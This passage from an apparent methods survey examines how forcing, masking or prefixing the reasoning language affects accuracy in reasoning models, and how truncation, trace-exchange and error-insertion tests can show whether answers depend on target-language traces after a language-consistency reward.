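Li and colleagues also studied individual switches. Where the model changed language, they blocked the change, let the model finish, and compared the new final answer with the original. At other points, where the model could plausibly have continued in either Chinese or English, they forced a switch. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the version with the switch reached the correct answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if both were right or both were wrong.

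For Gaokao Cloze, Li and colleagues labelled 2,670 switches, of which 382 were beneficial, 268 harmful and 2,020 neutral. Almost a quarter of the interventions therefore changed whether the final answer was correct. Language may not be the reason, because changing any word can alter the rest of a long solution. Replacing words at the same points with others in the same language would show how many answers change anyway, but they describe no such control.

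They then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a switch will help. During decoding, the probe blocked switches it predicted to be harmful and forced those it predicted to be beneficial. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five random divisions of the problems into training, validation and test sets. The utility score rises when the probe blocks a harmful switch or forces a beneficial one, and falls when it does the opposite.

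| Problems | Gain in accuracy | Utility on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.62 ± 1.01 points | 0.0056 ± 0.0029 |
| Gaokao Cloze | 2.92 ± 2.12 points | 0.00014 ± 0.0040 |

If the five divisions were independent, the 95% intervals for the average gains would be about 0.4 to 2.9 points on MATH500 and 0.3 to 5.6 points on Gaokao Cloze. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the divisions reuse the same problems. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 problems, so the average gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test set. In a further test on AIME 2024, the largest gain was one problem.

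Accuracy rose more on Gaokao Cloze than on MATH500, even though utility on Gaokao Cloze was practically zero, meaning the probe had no measurable ability to tell beneficial switches from harmful ones. Some of the Gaokao Cloze gain may therefore have come from chance. The MATH500 result is more convincing because utility and accuracy both rose.

Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing is a "strategic reasoning behavior". The probe supports this only weakly, because the gains came from overriding the model's own choices. The gains show, at most, that the effect of a switch can be partly predicted from the model's activations. The model's natural switches would be evidence of a strategy if they helped more often than switches forced at similar points, after accounting for answers that any change of wording would alter.

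In more than 80,000 traces, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that semantically accurate switching was associated with correct answers and dense switching with incorrect ones. This observational evidence doesn't establish whether switching affects accuracy either, because difficult problems could produce both dense switching and wrong answers.

### Forcing Latin or Chinese script

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* masks by script instead of by language. It tests models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which characters are liars. Only the trace was masked, so the model could write its answer freely. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the last column, the trace could use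 three scripts, namely the question's own, Latin and Han.

| Language of the question | No mask | Own script only | Latin only | Han only | All three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 | 44 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 48 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 35 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 | 71 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 | 66 |

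Forcing Latin script raised accuracy substantially for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The largest relative gain was on Hindi questions, where the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 33% to 71%. Forcing Han script helped less reliably, with no average gain for Japanese. For English, French and Chinese, allowing only the question's script made almost no difference, while forcing the other script (Han for English and French, Latin for Chinese) lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points.

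The Chinese result differs from Li and colleagues' finding on MATH500. Restricting these models to Chinese characters lowered accuracy by one point on average, though the largest model gained two points. The loss in accuracy from staying in Chinese therefore depends on the model, the task or the mask, and may be close to zero.

The last column is a check on the method. A mask that allows all three scripts blocks very little of what the models normally write, so accuracy should stay about the same. It did for English, French, Chinese and Japanese, but not for Arabic or Hindi. Under this mask, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Arabic questions rose from 35% to 66%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hindi questions rose from 33% to 66%. Most of the Hindi gain from forcing Latin script also appeared when the model could still write Hindi.

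Unfinished traces can't fully explain these jumps. Without a mask, about 26% of the largest model's Hindi traces never reached an answer, but even if all of those had ended correctly, accuracy would have been only 59%. The 32-billion-parameter model finished almost every trace on the Arabic questions. Some other difference between the masked and unmasked runs must have affected the scores, so the Arabic and Hindi gains are unreliable estimates of the effect of language.

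Japanese is the most convincing case. Forcing Latin script raised accuracy by 21 points, whereas allowing all three scripts raised it by only three. This suggests that the distilled models solve these puzzles better when reasoning in Latin script, presumably in English, than when reasoning in Japanese.

### Instructions and prefixes

Researchers can constrain the reasoning language without masking by instructing the model to think in a particular language, or by starting the trace with a prefix, a sentence that the model then continues. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) uses a translation of "Ok, let me think step by step" as the prefix. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence in which the model says it will think in the target language.

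Zhao and colleagues compared instructions with prefixes on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages, using eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 distilled and Qwen3 families. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model. The target-language share is the proportion of a trace's sentences that a classifier assigned to the question's language.

| Language | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefix | Change in points | Target share, instruction | Target share, prefix |
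|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.3% | 69.5% | −1.8 | 96% | 96% |
| Chinese | 63.9% | 62.5% | −1.4 | 84% | 88% |
| French | 59.8% | 58.4% | −1.4 | 31% | 89% |
| German | 61.3% | 55.8% | −5.5 | 32% | 86% |
| Bengali | 46.8% | 41.0% | −5.8 | 6% | 90% |
| Swahili | 35.5% | 26.6% | −8.9 | 16% | 87% |
| Yoruba | 31.4% | 21.5% | −9.9 | 12% | 88% |

Models usually did not follow the instruction in languages with little training data and tended to reason in English. With the prefix, they wrote most of their sentences in the target language, but accuracy fell by almost ten points in Yoruba and by between one and two in French. Unlike a mask, a prefix does not stop a model from changing language later, so some traces still contained English.

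The English row shows the effect of the prefix, because the traces were in English with or without it. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points, and by six in one model, Qwen3-14B. If the prefix has the same effect in both languages, the change of language accounts for at most four of the ten points that Qwen3-14B lost in German.

The averages also combine gains and losses. With a prefix, Qwen3-14B fell from 69% to 52% accuracy in Bengali, while the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 51% to 62%, even though the share of its sentences in Bengali went from 1% to 91%. In Yoruba, two small models scored 8% and 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They probably often failed to give a readable answer, and such failures make a drop in accuracy look like a loss of reasoning ability.

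If a model does not always reason in the target language, its overall accuracy overstates how well it reasons in that language. *ExpLang* (2026) proposes two corrections: counting only the compliant responses, or counting every non-compliant response as wrong. Suppose a model told to reason in Swahili writes 60 traces in Swahili, with 30 correct answers, and 40 in English, with 32 correct. Its accuracy is 62% without correction, 50% among the Swahili traces, and 30% if the English traces count as wrong. The 50% figure is too high if the model complies more often on easy questions, and the 30% figure combines reasoning ability with compliance, so both should appear alongside the compliance rate.

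The effect of reasoning language on accuracy also depends on the task. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning in the question's language lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but raised it on questions about local culture. A model trained to reason in another language may not show the same pattern. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese. At best, it matched similar models that reasoned in English, and it scored 86.7% on a test of Japanese everyday morality, compared with 88.3% for the model it was trained from. The training data were mostly mathematics, programming and logic, which may have weakened its cultural judgement regardless of the language it reasoned in.

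### Testing where the gains of a drifted model come from

If a model becomes more accurate as it drifts into English, the gain may come from English reasoning ability it already had. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tests this with OLMo-2-7B, whose traces became almost entirely English after training on Chinese word problems. Park and colleagues gave the model every GSM8K test problem in both languages. Of the problems it solved in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% in English. They interpret this as support for the view that the model uses English reasoning to answer Chinese questions.

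However, any model that solves most problems in English is likely to have a high figure. The first four rows below give the published percentages and the remainder, and the last two are derived from them.

| Result on the same problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both languages | 46.4% | 79.7% |
| Correct only in English | 35.8% | 9.9% |
| Correct only in Chinese | 3.1% | 3.6% |
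| Wrong in both | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| All problems solved in English | 82.2% | 89.6% |
| Solved in English, among those solved in Chinese | 93.7% | 95.7% |

Easy problems are easy in both languages, which alone can produce a high overlap. After training, the model solved 89.6% of all the problems in English, so the 95.7% overlap is only six points above the base rate. Before training, when about 81% of the words in its output for Chinese questions were Chinese, the overlap was already 93.7%, or 11.5 points above the base rate at that time.

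Agreement beyond the base rate did not clearly increase. The overlap was 65% of the way from the base rate to 100% before training and 58% of the way afterwards, but the odds ratio, another measure of association, rose from about 6 to 15. The 95.7% figure is therefore little extra evidence for routing.

Other figures better support the idea that reasoning in English raises accuracy. The traces were in English, and accuracy on Chinese questions rose from about 50% to 83%, close to the 82% the model had achieved in English before training. But its English accuracy also rose by more than seven points, so training improved something besides the choice of language. A more direct test would be to give the original model the Chinese questions with an English prefix. If it scored about 83%, English reasoning would be enough to explain the gain.

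### Other reasons for a change in accuracy

Li and colleagues acknowledge that hard masking may itself reduce performance. Researchers can measure this with a control that constrains the model without changing its language, such as a mask that allows every language it normally uses or a prefix in its usual language. A second control can block the model's preferred token as often as the language mask does, but allow another word in the same language. If that lowers accuracy as much as blocking English does, the loss comes from overriding the model's token choices.

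Another problem with comparing questions in different languages is that translation can change their difficulty. QwQ-32B-Preview did better on MATH500 in English and on Gaokao Cloze in Chinese, each benchmark's original language. Familiarity from pretraining could explain both results, but so could small errors or unnatural wording in the translations, even though Li and colleagues reviewed them by hand. Comparing constrained and unconstrained answers to the same translated question largely avoids this problem.

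Even in a well-controlled comparison, equal accuracy would not show that a model used the steps it wrote. If the trace has no effect on the answer, forcing the model to write it in Korean won't lower accuracy. To rule this out, researchers have to change the trace, for example by truncating it or replacing it with another, and see whether the answer changes.

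## Testing whether the target-language text carries the reasoning

Even if a language reward raises a model's consistency score and human readers confirm that the traces are in the target language, the model's answers may no longer depend on the written steps.

The hypotheses predict different results if a researcher edits the trace for the Korean problem about Vigo's age. In the original trace, Vigo is now 22 and his brother is 10, and the model answers 32. If the researcher changes 22 to 24, a model that uses this step should answer 34, while a model with a surface repair should still answer 32. Deleting the step should cause errors in the first model and make no difference to the second.

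A model could also reason in equations, which belong to no language, and surround them with Korean sentences that contribute nothing. Its answers would then depend on the trace but not on the Korean text, so researchers need to alter the sentences and equations separately.

Most of the tests change the trace and measure the effect on the answer. Let P(a | x, c) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question x after trace c, and let c′ be the altered trace. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, use three measures:

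Δp = P(a | x, c) − P(a | x, c′)

Δlog p = log P(a | x, c) − log P(a | x, c′)

Φ = 1 if the most probable answer is no longer a, and 0 otherwise

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, Δp is 0.3 but Φ is 0, because the answer stays the same. The first two measures therefore detect smaller effects, but they require access to the model's probabilities. All three work when the original answer was wrong, whereas a fall in accuracy can reveal dependence only for questions the model originally got right.

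### Cutting the trace short

In a truncation test, the researcher cuts the trace at several points and has the model answer immediately after each cut. If the model answers correctly after a short part of the trace, it did not need the rest.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran this test in 11 languages. They used a translated set of AIME competition problems and MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems manually translated into ten languages. A prefix kept each trace in the question's language. On MGSM, they retained 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of each trace's sentences, then closed the reasoning section and made the model answer with a number.

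A correct answer after a cut could simply be a copy of an answer already in the visible text. To separate these cases, Liu and colleagues recorded a(r), the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of the trace, and g(r), the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part. They then calculated a latent reasoning score:

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

The product inside the integral is the share of problems that the model answers correctly before the answer appears in the text. The score averages this share over all cuts.

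| Model and problems | Language | Average accuracy over all cuts | LRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, MGSM | English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same model, MGSM | Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Same model, AIME | English | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Nemotron-32B, MGSM | English | 0.88 | 0.11 |

With no trace, the distilled model still solved about 20% of the MGSM problems in English, French and Chinese. Liu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of latent reasoning, meaning computation in the model's hidden layers that it does not write down. The evidence is good for the easier problems with no trace, but a high LRS is less conclusive at later cuts because the visible text may contain everything except the last step. If the trace stops after giving the brothers' ages as 22 and 10, then 32 has not appeared, but the model needs only one addition and may have relied on both written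 ages.

The lower Swahili score does not show that the model relies more on its trace in Swahili, because the model also solves fewer Swahili problems with the full trace. Figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that its accuracy with full traces is about 95% in English and 45% in Swahili. Dividing its average accuracy across the truncation points by these figures gives roughly 0.8 in both languages. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have scored answers differently, but it shows why accuracy with truncated traces needs to be compared with the same model's accuracy with the full trace.

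Nemotron-32B, which Liu and colleagues describe as trained with reinforcement learning, had high accuracy but a low LRS. It often wrote the correct answer within the first 20% of its sentences and then kept checking it. Cutting such a trace in half would rarely change the answer, even if the first fifth was essential. Early success therefore shows that the later text was unnecessary, but it is evidence of surface repair only if the model succeeds before writing the steps the problem requires.

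Memorised answers can also make a trace look unnecessary. Liu and colleagues took MGSM questions that the models had solved without a trace and changed one number in each, intending to change the answer. Without a trace, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 32% of the English questions. With a new trace, it did so on 20%. Both figures overstate memorisation, because about 10% of the edited questions had the same answer as before. When the researchers instead reworded the questions without changing the answers, the model solved 81% without a trace. Memorisation probably explains some of the model's success without a trace, but not most of it.

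A truncation test of a language reward should therefore leave out questions that any of the compared models can answer without a trace. Harder problems are also more informative, since on AIME the models rarely reached the answer before writing it.

### Exchanging traces

A researcher can also give a model a question with a trace from another language and see whether the answer follows the trace. Zhao and colleagues did this on MGSM with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using traces the model had written when answering the same questions in different languages. The results differed most clearly between Chinese and Telugu.

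| Language of the question | Accuracy with the Chinese trace | Accuracy with the Telugu trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 40% |
| Telugu | 87% | 38% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the trace. The model could solve most of the problems in Chinese but usually failed when given its own Telugu reasoning. This is strong evidence that it used something in the trace, though possibly only the final number.

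Zhao and colleagues translated the weak traces into English and repeated the exchange to test whether the problem was their language or their content. They report that translated Swahili and Telugu traces usually worked better than the originals. However, their published figures, averaged over the 11 question languages, show a gain of about two points for Swahili and a loss of about three for Telugu. Both changes are small compared with the gap of nearly 50 points between Chinese and Telugu traces, so most of that gap probably came from the reasoning steps themselves. Machine translation could also have introduced errors.

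For a model trained with a language reward, the most useful swap is between its new target-language trace and the off-language trace it wrote before training. If both traces reach the correct answer, accuracy won't show whether the model uses them, so researchers should concentrate on questions where the two traces reach different answers. If the model's answer changes with the trace, it depends on the trace; if it stays the same, it probably comes from somewhere else.

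Removing the final answer from each trace before the exchange would prevent the model from copying it. The researcher can then see whether the target-language steps contain enough information for the model to finish the problem.

### Inserting errors

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models follow errors in their traces. They changed one number in the last sentence of each trace and measured the fall in accuracy and the share of answers that matched the false number. In a separate test, they removed the last third of the trace. The table gives results for three models on MGSM, with losses in percentage points.

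| Model and language | Loss after removing the last third | Loss after changing a number | Answers matching the false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B, English | 43 | 74 | 56% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B, Chinese | 29 | 69 | 71% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B, English | 26 | 16 | 12% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B, Chinese | 14 | 64 | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, English | 76 | 22 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 60 | 18 | 2% |

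One false number in the trace harmed the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's Chinese answers more than removing a third of the trace did. Zhao and colleagues interpret sensitivity to errors as a sign that a model uses its trace faithfully. But a model that copied the last number and ignored the rest of the trace would also be very sensitive to this error. The result shows that the end of the trace affects the answer, but gives little evidence about the preceding steps.

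Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern and almost never repeated the false number. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the problems and answers during training. Memory alone does not explain the truncation result, because a model that remembered the answers should not have lost 76 points when the last third of the trace was removed. The model may have taken the correct number from an earlier sentence or recalculated it. Or it may often have failed to give a usable answer after the truncation.

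If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted into the trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read it and noticed the error. A better test is to change an intermediate result, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest. If the model carries the false value forward, or points out the error and corrects it, it is using the trace. But if the later text repeats the false value and the final answer is still the original one, surface repair is the better explanation.

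An intervention can also raise accuracy. Removing the last third of the Telugu traces raised the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 22 points, from about 18% to 40%. The removed text was evidently lowering accuracy, perhaps because the reasoning had gone wrong by then. If an intervention improves some answers and worsens others, the two effects offset each other in the average, so researchers should count every answer that changes in either direction.

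Resck and colleagues used milder and broader alterations. In one, they replaced a single word with its opposite. In another, they replaced every character of the trace with a dot to test whether the model needs the text's content or only the additional tokens. This second method is easy to adapt to language rewards. Replacing only the sentences with dots, and then only the equations, would show which part affects the answer.

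### The language of the hidden layers

A different approach examines the model's internal computation. A language model passes each token through a series of layers and produces the next token only from the last one. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an earlier layer, which shows the token that the layer's state most resembles.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* applies the logit lens to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as they solve knights-and-knaves puzzles. It records the script of the most probable token at every layer and compares it with the script of the written trace. For Hindi puzzles, Latin-script tokens dominated the hidden layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the final layers. As the number of people in the puzzles rose from two to eight, the Latin share increased in both the hidden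 layers and the trace.

Across the three models, the correlations between the hidden and written shares of a script ranged from 0.72 to almost 1.00 for Arabic puzzles and from 0.88 to 0.94 for Hindi puzzles. The researchers conclude that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. However, each correlation uses only seven points, one per difficulty level. The approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 is 0.46 to 0.99, and the interval for 0.72 includes zero. Both shares also change with difficulty, so they could be correlated without either affecting the other.

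Even conclusive evidence of English-like hidden states would not show that a Korean trace is a surface repair. Each Korean sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for every later token, so the model can store an intermediate result in that sentence and use it later, even if the hidden states in between resemble English words.

The logit lens is also biased towards languages with many tokens in the model's vocabulary. It describes every state with a token from that vocabulary, so a state that represents a concept in no particular language may be closest to an English word. Conversely, if the states behind a Korean trace were closest to Korean words, the answer could still have come from memory.

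Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer instead of the script. They measured how highly each layer ranked the answer's first token and found very similar curves in all 11 languages. They also found that hidden states for German and other well-resourced languages closely resembled those for the English versions of the same problems, even when the model answered incorrectly. They suggest that reasoning in these languages follows an English-centred pathway. The similar curves are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because the correct answer is the same number in every language.

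Both studies describe associations. To show that a hidden state affects an answer, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the answer changed. Neither study reports such an experiment, and neither compares a model's hidden layers before and after training with a language reward.

### Comparing the steps

If training preserves the reasoning, the new trace should usually contain the same kinds of steps as the old one, though it may order them differently. Researchers can compare the two traces by extracting three things from each:

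- intermediate results, such as "Vigo is now 22";
- checks, where the model tests a result it already has;
- corrections, where it abandons a result or method.

Intermediate results are the easiest to match because numbers usually look the same in both languages. Matching checks and corrections requires bilingual annotators, who should not know which model wrote which trace.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* usefully defines a step as a sentence that states a numerical result or explicitly evaluates one of the answer options. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rejected a count of all sentences because it was almost the same as the number of words divided by 12. Under that count, a model that wrote half as much would appear to have lost half its reasoning, even if it had removed only repetition.

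Length is a serious problem here because a language reward can change how much a model writes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos dropped three of their original seven measures because those measures tracked length, and they also had to drop a claim that fine-tuning had made loops 29 times less common. Their threshold, a correlation of 0.6 with length, is fairly lenient, since length accounts for 36% of the variation in a measure at that threshold. Comparing traces of similar length on the same question is a further check.

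A long, fluent trace may also contain no calculation. While preparing their reinforcement learning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their draft reward gave full marks to such a trace, and then added a "work gate", which requires an intermediate value other than the final answer. The same rule would help identify surface repairs, although a model could satisfy it with one irrelevant number.

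They also penalised repetition during generation, which lowered the base model's accuracy by 0.4 points and the fine-tuned Greek model's by 9.7. They conclude that the repeated passages, though they look useless, were part of the Greek model's reasoning. This is plausible, but Greek words consist of more tokens than English ones, so the penalty may simply have made it harder for the model to write Greek.

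Comparing steps cannot show that a model uses them. A model could write the same five intermediate results as before and ignore them all, or omit two because it no longer needs to write them down. The comparison is most useful for choosing where to insert errors. If a step appears in both traces, researchers can insert an error there in each and compare the effects.

### The baseline

A repaired trace may fail these tests because the model never depended on its traces, even when they were off-language. For example, cutting Korean traces in half might change only 10% of a model's answers. If cutting its earlier English traces in half also changed 10%, the language reward did not cause the low dependence, and the result is not evidence of a surface repair.

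The appropriate baseline is a second version of the model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same questions and with the same seeds, but without the language reward. Let R be the share of answers that change after an alteration. The effect of the reward on reliance is then

R(with reward) − R(without reward)

A clearly negative result suggests surface repair. A result near zero is consistent with preserved reasoning, as long as both values of R are well above zero.

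This comparison still mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the language, because one version may write in Korean and the other in English. Resck and colleagues show how much the language alone can matter by testing four instruction-tuned models on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. On questions that mainly required knowledge, changing one word of the trace affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They propose that models depend more on written reasoning in languages where they cannot easily recall the answer.

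The effect was much weaker on questions about mathematics and formal logic. Among knowledge questions that a model answered validly in both languages, the one-word change altered only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For the mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40. The models gave valid responses to 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, so the Yoruba results may come from an unrepresentative set of questions. These models also had no special training to produce long reasoning traces.

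Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect of language also differs between models. False numbers caused far greater losses in Chinese than in English in the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, but similar losses in both languages in the 7-billion-parameter one. A baseline from another model, language or subject could therefore be misleading.

Researchers can separate the two effects by adding a third condition, in which the version without the reward is given a prefix that makes it reason in the target language. Forcing the language can itself lower accuracy, as described in the previous section, so this condition should supplement the unforced one.

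None of the studies discussed here has run truncation, exchange or corruption tests on matched models trained with and without a language-consistency reward. In the closest study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared matching Greek reinforcement learning runs with and without a language reward. The run with the reward ended with the same accuracy as the run without it, and almost the same share of mostly Greek traces (98.0% versus 98.2%). But the model already reasoned in Greek before either run, so the reward had almost nothing to correct. They do not report whether altering the traces changed the answers.

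### Reading the results

The table below gives the most reasonable interpretation of each pattern. "Baseline" means the version without the language reward, both with its usual traces and with traces forced into the target language.

| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| Cuts and errors change answers about as often as in the baseline, and answers follow exchanged traces | Preserved reasoning |
| Answers rarely change after any alteration, but often change in the baseline | Surface repair |
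| Answers rarely change in either version | Uninformative about the reward, because neither version needs its trace on these questions |
| Late cuts have no effect, but errors in early steps change the answer | The early steps carry the reasoning, and the rest is checking or padding |
| Only the last number affects the answer | Copying, which leaves the role of the earlier steps unknown |
| Altering equations changes answers, but altering sentences does not, unlike in the baseline | Mixed result, with reasoning preserved in the equations and surface repair of the sentences |
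| The steps match the baseline's, but altering them has no effect | Surface repair, if altering the baseline's steps does have an effect |
| Hidden layers resemble English, but the answers depend on target-language steps | Preserved reasoning, whatever the language of the hidden layers |
| Many responses contain no usable answer, or accuracy is close to guessing | Uninformative until the format or difficulty changes |

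In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model twice on Korean mathematics problems, once without a language reward and once with it. Without the reward, 6% of the words in the model's traces are Korean and its accuracy is 64%. With the reward, 97% are Korean and its accuracy is 61%. The developer selects 400 new questions that neither version can answer without a trace, then alters the traces in four ways. The figures for each alteration show the share of answers that change.

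| Alteration | No reward, English traces | No reward, forced into Korean | With reward, Korean traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace in half | 71% | 69% | 70% |
| Change an intermediate result and let the model continue | 58% | 55% | 56% |
| Replace equations with dots | 47% | 49% | 66% |
| Replace sentences with dots | 33% | 34% | 9% |

The first two rows are almost the same in all three conditions, so the version with the reward still depends on its trace. If the developer had looked only at these rows, the reasoning would have seemed preserved.

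In the last two rows, removing the sentences changes 34% of the answers when the version without the reward reasons in Korean, but only 9% in the version with the reward. Both sets of traces are in Korean, so the language cannot explain the difference. With 400 questions in each condition, the 95% interval for the 25-point difference is roughly 20 to 30 points. That interval accounts only for the choice of questions, so the developer would still need to repeat both training runs with other seeds.

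The developer then compares the steps in traces of similar length. Both versions state about five intermediate results per trace, mostly in equations. The version without the reward also averages 1.5 checks written in words, compared with 0.3 in the version with the reward. This fits the mixed reading, since the equations still contain the calculation, but the Korean sentences have lost most of their checks and have little effect on the answer. The consistency score of 97% leaves out the equations, so it measures only the sentences.
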